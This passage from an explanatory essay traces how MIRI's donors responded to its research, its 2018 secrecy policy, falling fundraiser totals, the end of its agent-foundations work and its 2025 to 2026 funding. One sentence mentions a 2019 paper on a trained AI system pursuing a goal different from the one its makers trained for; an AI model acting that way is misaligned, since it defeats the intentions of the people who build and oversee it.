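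Open Philanthropy could have justified giving anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose an amount in between that was meant to signal its attitude. It also said that it would probably need to see a stronger case for the research within two years. A person giving a few hundred dollars cannot send such a message through the size of the gift. They can write a post, as Cotton-Barratt did, though the staff may not read it.

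Mowshowitz thought a small donation mattered mainly for the message it sent. He believed effective altruists had more than enough money to fund MIRI fully, so his $10,000 mattered most as a costly signal that he had thought hard and trusted the staff. He refused to attach a match or any other condition. But readers could not examine the private information behind his trust, so if they gave because he had, the number of donors would grow without any new evidence.

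### Did friendship and belonging matter more?

Nearly all of these donors knew people at MIRI, and that probably affected them. Friendship can mislead a donor, but it also lets a donor learn whether researchers are honest and hard-working, so these friendships alone do not show that the donors judged badly.

Two of the cases allow a rough test of whether friendship explains the donations. Hoskin had friends at MIRI and several other groups, but he also gave a significant sum to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small organisation that ran on about $117,000 in 2017, where he had none. Cotton-Barratt had been talking with MIRI's researchers for about three years before he gave anything. He also gave up a small tax advantage by not donating to his own employer, because he worried about bias. Friendship may have made both men more willing to listen to MIRI, but it does not explain Hoskin's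 gift to the institute or why Cotton-Barratt started giving when he did. Mowshowitz's case is harder to judge because his friendships, his private information and his high opinion of the research all came from the same people.

The desire to belong is easier to see in how donors talked to one another. Reinhart urged them to "stand up and be counted" by posting about their gifts, so that others would see they were not acting alone. He cited an essay by Yudkowsky on why people like them find it hard to cooperate, and asked critics to write up their doubts too. In the discussion of Karnofsky's critique, a volunteer for Wikimedia, the charity behind Wikipedia, said that people who donate even a small amount "feel like part of the team". The remark was about another charity, but it would apply at least as well to a forum whose readers shared a vocabulary and often met in person.

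Yudkowsky's writing may have been the deepest influence on donors. According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky found AI safety so hard to explain that he decided to teach people how to think first. Many donors therefore learned from one man about the danger, how to judge arguments about it, and the proposed research. Karnofsky suspected that fans of the essays credited Yudkowsky with superior rationality because the essays seemed insightful. He said that enjoyable essays about what makes a good basketball player would not show that their author could play.

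But Karnofsky had read most of the same essays, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little in them, and he still advised people not to give. Reading Yudkowsky was evidently not enough to make someone donate. It probably did more to make the research seem worth considering, because someone who had already agreed with an author for hundreds of pages would be less put off by a theorem with no obvious use.

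## How did donors respond when the research went secret and then ended?

MIRI lost some donors because of its secrecy, including a supporter of many years who explained his decision publicly, but most of the decline in its fundraising had other causes. When MIRI gave up the research, it had enough in reserve to continue without asking donors for more. It held its next fundraiser in December 2025, by which time it was campaigning to stop the race to build superhuman AI. About 350 people gave, 155 of whom had given before.

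### Why did MIRI stop publishing most of its work?

MIRI began holding back results in early 2017 and explained the policy in November 2018. Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that most results would now stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

Soares called the aim of the research "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten, Soares could not make sense of the idea that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity too. Students today can avoid that confusion because later mathematicians worked out clear concepts. Soares thought people were just as confused about what it means to aim a powerful machine at a goal.

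Clear concepts might also help people who want to build more powerful AI and care little about safety. Soares gave two contrasting examples. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result instead of a single number. It guards against rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster, so publishing it carries no such risk. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but researchers relied on it when they developed machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which example its own ideas would resemble.

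According to Soares, MIRI's researchers had been shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They found they could think more freely on retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private. Secrecy let them have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to release. They also didn't have to explain half-formed ideas to outsiders. Soares compared these ideas to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

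The risk that publishing would help others build dangerous AI depended on how soon such AI would arrive. Soares conceded that if deep learning was already close to producing it, MIRI's theories were unlikely to change how people built it, so publishing them would do less harm. But MIRI's staff disagreed about the timing, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if powerful AI was near. Deep learning has since greatly advanced AI, so publishing was probably less dangerous than MIRI feared.

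Soares also acknowledged that under the policy MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get less feedback from other scientists, and have more trouble raising money, because donors could not easily tell whether the work deserved support. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, but it now seemed workable, partly because MIRI was less short of money. People who gave in 2017 because they admired a published theorem had therefore helped make it possible for MIRI to publish less.

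MIRI still published some of its research. In 2018 Garrabrant and his colleague Abram Demski published "Embedded Agency", an introduction to the mathematical programme. In 2019 Garrabrant and several collaborators released a paper on how a trained AI system might pursue a different goal from the one its makers trained it for. The secrecy mostly covered MIRI's newer, software-based work, which included a search for an alternative to the way deep learning systems learn. Soares warned that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't like the new work either, so donors could at least guess what it was like from the published mathematics.

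Donors lost one of their few regular checks on MIRI, its yearly forecasts of its own progress. In its review of 2018, MIRI made no forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose.

### Could a donor support research that outsiders couldn't see?

Ben Hoskin had donated to MIRI for many years and had called it "basically irreplaceable" a year earlier, but at the end of 2018 he decided that he could not in good faith give to it again. He had some sympathy with the secrecy policy, since he did not want researchers to publish something dangerous just to please their funders. But he thought that donors risked paying frauds if they gave to anyone claiming to have important secrets. He thought MIRI's silence could also mean that its researchers had produced nothing worth publishing, or that they enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets.

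Hoskin considered several ways to solve this problem. Donors could rely on the researchers' moral character if they knew it to be impeccable, but he did not think this was true of MIRI or many other organisations. Large donors could also read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else, but he saw no sign that MIRI had arranged this. He gave instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

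His opinion hardly changed in 2019. In his 2020 review he still thought well of MIRI's staff and of the little they released, but he could not endorse funding a large organisation for many years without tangible evidence. Besides the secrecy, he had also pointed in 2018 to MIRI's large budget and reserves.

Hoskin is the clearest example of a donor whose support depended on being able to see the research. He cared about the cause, had friends at MIRI and admired its earlier work, but he stopped giving when he could no longer judge the results.

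Others thought he was too strict. One LessWrong reader replied that donors had not lost much, because hardly anyone had checked MIRI's work even when it was public. This reader had wasted a lot of effort trying to understand the early papers and was happy to wait a few years for a good explanation. Many donors probably had a similar experience, but the few outside checks mattered. A favourable review of logical induction helped persuade Open Philanthropy to increase its support in 2017, and an outsider could not review a result that MIRI kept secret. Even this reader relied on MIRI's annual reports and occasional papers, and would have been sorry to lose them.

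A researcher funded by MIRI suggested that donors could judge an organisation by its public output alone and treat its secret research much like overhead. By that measure, MIRI was becoming worse value for money, because its spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to about $6 million in 2019 while it kept more of its results private.

The announcement did not start a large public argument. Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), the LessWrong post that linked to it, drew twelve comments, four of them from one reader. The policy did not deter Open Philanthropy either. Its 2019 and 2020 grants, made after MIRI had explained the policy, were the two largest it gave for MIRI's general support, measured per year of funding.

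### What happened to the fundraisers?

MIRI opened its 2018 fundraiser four days after it explained the policy. MIRI (2018) set a main target of $500,000, which would let the year's income cover the next year's ordinary spending, and a higher target of $1.2 million in case it grew quickly. It already had about a year and a half of reserves, according to a version of the appeal that MIRI (2018) posted for effective altruists.

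MIRI's fundraising goal for 2019 was $1 million. MIRI (2019) told donors that their support had helped it double the size of its research team in two years. Donors could check that claim, but they couldn't learn from it what the larger team had discovered.

The table compares these drives with the record drive before them and the next one MIRI held. The matching figures leave out some employers' matching schemes, so the 2017 and 2019 amounts from other donors are upper limits.

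| Drive | Goal | Raised | From matching | From other donors | Number of donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $625,000 to $1.25 million | $2,504,625 | At least $300,000 | At most $2.2 million | 358 |
| 2018 | $500,000 to $1.2 million | $951,817 | About $352,000 | About $600,000 | 348 |
| 2019 | $1 million | $601,120 | At least $46,000 | At most $555,000 | Over 259 |
| 2025 | $6 million | $3,402,437 | $1.6 million | $1.8 million | About 350 |

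The total fell between the 2017 and 2018 drives because cryptocurrency donations dropped from roughly $1.7 million to about $57,000. That drop is about as large as the fall in the total, so other donations held steady or rose a little. The 2018 result therefore doesn't show that secrecy was already driving ordinary donors away, although many of them may have decided what to give before they read the announcement.

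The full-year figures for 2018 look slightly worse. Contributors fell from 745 to 637. MIRI attributed most of this to a 27% drop in new donors, while the number of returning donors kept growing. Secrecy should deter newcomers most, because they have the least reason to trust the staff. But MIRI didn't explain its secrecy policy until most of the year had passed, and the end of the cryptocurrency boom probably kept some newcomers away too.

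### Did secrecy cause the fall in 2019?

The 2019 fundraiser brought in $351,000 less than the one before. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) lists eight possible reasons and says that MIRI did not know how much each mattered. The earlier figures rule out some of them as main causes.

Some donors told MIRI that they were waiting for a better ether price before giving again. This may explain why MIRI didn't repeat its 2017 success, but it can't explain much of the fall from 2018 to 2019. Cryptocurrency holders gave only about $57,000 in 2018, so losing all of them would account for only a sixth of the fall.

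The loss of matching money mattered far more. In 2018, donors to MIRI had $229,000 matched through the Double Up Drive, another campaign run by poker players, and also used matches from WeTrust, Facebook and their employers. In 2019, the only matches left were those from employers and Facebook's on Giving Tuesday, a yearly day of charity appeals. Facebook's $7 million, open to charities of every kind, ran out in 14 seconds. MIRI's supporters had set alarms for the 5 a.m. start in California and secured $45,915 of it. That money and the supporters' own gifts that day made up about a fifth of the fundraiser's total.

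If employers matched about as much in 2019 as they had in 2018, the total from matching fell by roughly $244,000, or 70% of the whole decline. On that assumption, other gifts fell from about $600,000 to $493,000, or 18%. Losing the matches may also have caused part of that 18% fall, since some people give only when someone will match their gifts.

Several donors had told MIRI that the secrecy policy was a problem. Some disagreed with it, and others felt they couldn't compare MIRI with other charities without more published research. Even if secrecy caused the whole 18% fall, it cost the fundraiser about $107,000, less than 2% of what MIRI spent that year. The cost could be higher if secrecy put off a donor who would otherwise have made a very large gift. MIRI received no gift above $100,000 during the 2019 drive, but it usually depended on one to four large donors, many of whom gave only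 once or irregularly, so a bad year could also be due to chance.

Larger institutional grants could have had the same effect as secrecy. Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a third of MIRI's budget, and MIRI thought some donors might believe it had grown too large for their money to make much difference. The two explanations are hard to separate, and Hoskin, for example, gave both reasons. But Open Philanthropy's biggest grant can't have influenced the 2019 fundraiser, because it came two months later.

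MIRI's remaining explanations concern the donors' circumstances. A change to US tax law in 2018 led some to alter the size and timing of their gifts. Others who had been earning money to give it away had since taken jobs working directly on the problems they cared about. MIRI had also been advising supporters to give sooner, so some may have given in 2017 or 2018 what they would otherwise have given in 2019.

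### How did the research end?

In November 2018 Soares wrote that nobody working on the new research expected it to end soon. Some hoped it would eventually let them tackle every basic problem in making advanced AI safe. MIRI's next annual review still described the progress as steady and significant, though slower than MIRI would have liked.

In December 2020 MIRI reported that this work, its main new effort since 2017, was making too little progress. It was looking for a new direction, and some staff would leave. Hoskin had published his review for that year days earlier.

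The report partly answers his question about what the silence meant. The researchers had not been withholding a breakthrough. But failure is common in ambitious research, and MIRI announced this one when most outsiders had no way of finding out. It had spent $17.4 million from 2018 to 2020, some of it on the public mathematics, recruitment and running the organisation. Because most of the results stayed private, donors still could not judge whether the idea had been a reasonable gamble.

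Five months after publishing the disappointing news, MIRI received almost $20 million in cryptocurrency from Buterin and an anonymous investor. Neither has said what they thought of the report, and they may not have read it. But it was public, so at least they did not make their support depend on whether the secret research had worked.

The mathematical work continued for a while after the newer research ended, and Garrabrant presented new results in 2021. But MIRI's leaders were losing hope that any technical work would be ready in time. In April 2022, Yudkowsky's post "Death with Dignity" argued that humanity was not going to solve the problem of making powerful AI safe. Thiel, who had stopped giving years earlier, read it as confirmation that the group had given up on technology.

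Donors who wanted to prevent a catastrophe could accept the change that followed, because if nobody can make powerful AI safe in time, stopping people from building it serves the same purpose. Donors who wanted good mathematics had lost their reason to give, and those who wanted powerful AI to arrive safely might now find MIRI working against them.

MIRI scaled back after its team peaked in size in 2020. It then turned to public communication and policy, and its agent foundations researchers left. MIRI still pays for what it calls "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research".

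### Did anyone ask for their money back?

MIRI's 2025 appeal and its later account of the fundraiser do not mention any donor who objected to the change or wanted a refund, but a charity would be unlikely to publicize such complaints. Donors who had given without conditions also had little claim to a refund. The only limits MIRI has announced on even its largest gift were on timing.

Refusing to give again would also have had little effect, because from 2022 MIRI was spending its reserves and hardly asking for money. For the same reason, the steep fall in contributions after 2021 is not good evidence that donors were protesting.

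Hoskin's refusal to donate in 2018 is the best-documented objection. He objected to MIRI's secrecy, two years before MIRI admitted that it was disappointed with the research.

### Who pays for the mathematics now?

At least part of the money comes from Tallinn, one of the programme's earliest supporters. He funds the Eisenstat Research Program and a network of agent foundations researchers through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2025 the fund recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat programme, more than a third of what it recommended for MIRI in the same round.

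These grants are a better test of whether donors still value the mathematics than gifts to MIRI, since they support the research without Yudkowsky, Soares or the public campaign. They suggest that some of the fund's recommenders still value the research. But they don't show that Tallinn preferred it to political advocacy, because he didn't choose the grants alone and was also supporting the campaign to halt AI development.

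They also show how much smaller the work has become. Even the $593,000 is only about 12% of the $5.1 million that MIRI spent on all research in 2023. MIRI's accounts now overstate its spending on technical research because they include most of its policy work under that heading. Most of the $2.3 million it planned to spend on research in 2026 was probably for studying how governments could monitor computer chips and enforce a halt.

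### Did the old donors return in 2025?

In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI said it was unsure how many of its past funders would support its communications and policy work, and that the fundraiser's result would help it plan. Its goal was $6 million, with $4.4 million from donors and a $1.6 million match from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The drive began badly. Late in December, a LessWrong reader noticed that donors had given only about $273,000 and feared that MIRI would lose over a million dollars of the match. A part-time employee of the fund confirmed that any money donors failed to match would go back to Tallinn. The employee guessed that without a matching offer, the fund would have given MIRI somewhat less. So for most of the month, each dollar donated brought MIRI another dollar in matching funds.

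Donors rallied at the end, giving $1,287,584 on or after Christmas Day, including $582,427 on New Year's Eve. MIRI first counted just over $1.6 million, barely enough to secure the full match, and later raised the figure to $1,802,437 as late cheques and employers' contributions came in. That total was about 41% of the $4.4 million MIRI sought from donors.

| Donors | Number | Share of gifts | Average gift |
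|---|---|---|---|
| Had given before | 155 | 62% | About $7,200 |
| New | 195 | 38% | About $3,500 |

MIRI called its 2025 fundraiser its strongest ever, which is true if matching money is included. Without it, the 2017 drive raised more, but Buterin and Calderon gave over $1.1 million of that total and everyone else gave about $1.1 million. In 2025, almost the same number of donors gave $1.8 million while cryptocurrency prices were weak. Even allowing for inflation, MIRI's wider circle of supporters seems to have given at least as much for a public campaign as it had for research. However, MIRI has not published the largest gifts of 2025, and a few of them could account for much of the difference.

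Some donors gave both while the research was secret and after it ended. In 2019, when much of its research was secret, MIRI thanked Richard Schwall, Simon Sáfár and Cliff Hyra for getting up early on Giving Tuesday. All three are also among the donors it thanked for giving about $5,000 or more in 2025.

Donors like these can't have cared only about the mathematics, because MIRI was no longer doing much of it. They were probably loyal to the goal of preventing a catastrophe, or to the people running MIRI. The fundraiser can't show which mattered more, because Yudkowsky and Soares led the research and then the campaign. Some returning donors may also have first given before 2013, when the organisation did little mathematics and a lot of advocacy. For them, MIRI was going back to something like the work they had originally supported.

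The 155 donors who came back are also only about 3% of the more than 4,800 people who have ever given to MIRI. Even if nine out of ten past donors had wanted only mathematics, the remaining tenth would number over 460, three times as many as came back. The fundraiser is therefore compatible with a large loss of donors who cared about the theory, but it doesn't prove one. People stop giving for many ordinary reasons, and MIRI had gone six years without a fundraiser to remind them.

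### The gifts of 2026

Two large donors then made the shortfall irrelevant. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million goal. This is probably the Ethereum investor on MIRI's list of major donors for that year. The donor seems to have based the size of the gift on the goal, much as MIRI had hoped donors would when it replaced matching with spending targets in 2015.

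Shortly afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than any single grant Open Philanthropy had made to MIRI from his and Cari Tuna's fortune. The gift made him MIRI's second-largest individual donor, after the investor who gave the MKR tokens. Open Philanthropy's staff had supported the mathematics for years while remaining sceptical that it would be useful. MIRI's announcement does not give Moskovitz's reasons. He may think more highly of the public campaign than of the mathematics, or he may be more worried about AI than he was in 2020.

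Together, the fundraiser and these two gifts brought in $16.3 million. Moskovitz supplied 61% of it, and the about 350 donors to the December drive supplied 11%. MIRI expected to spend $8 million in 2026, and at that rate the new money alone would last about two years.
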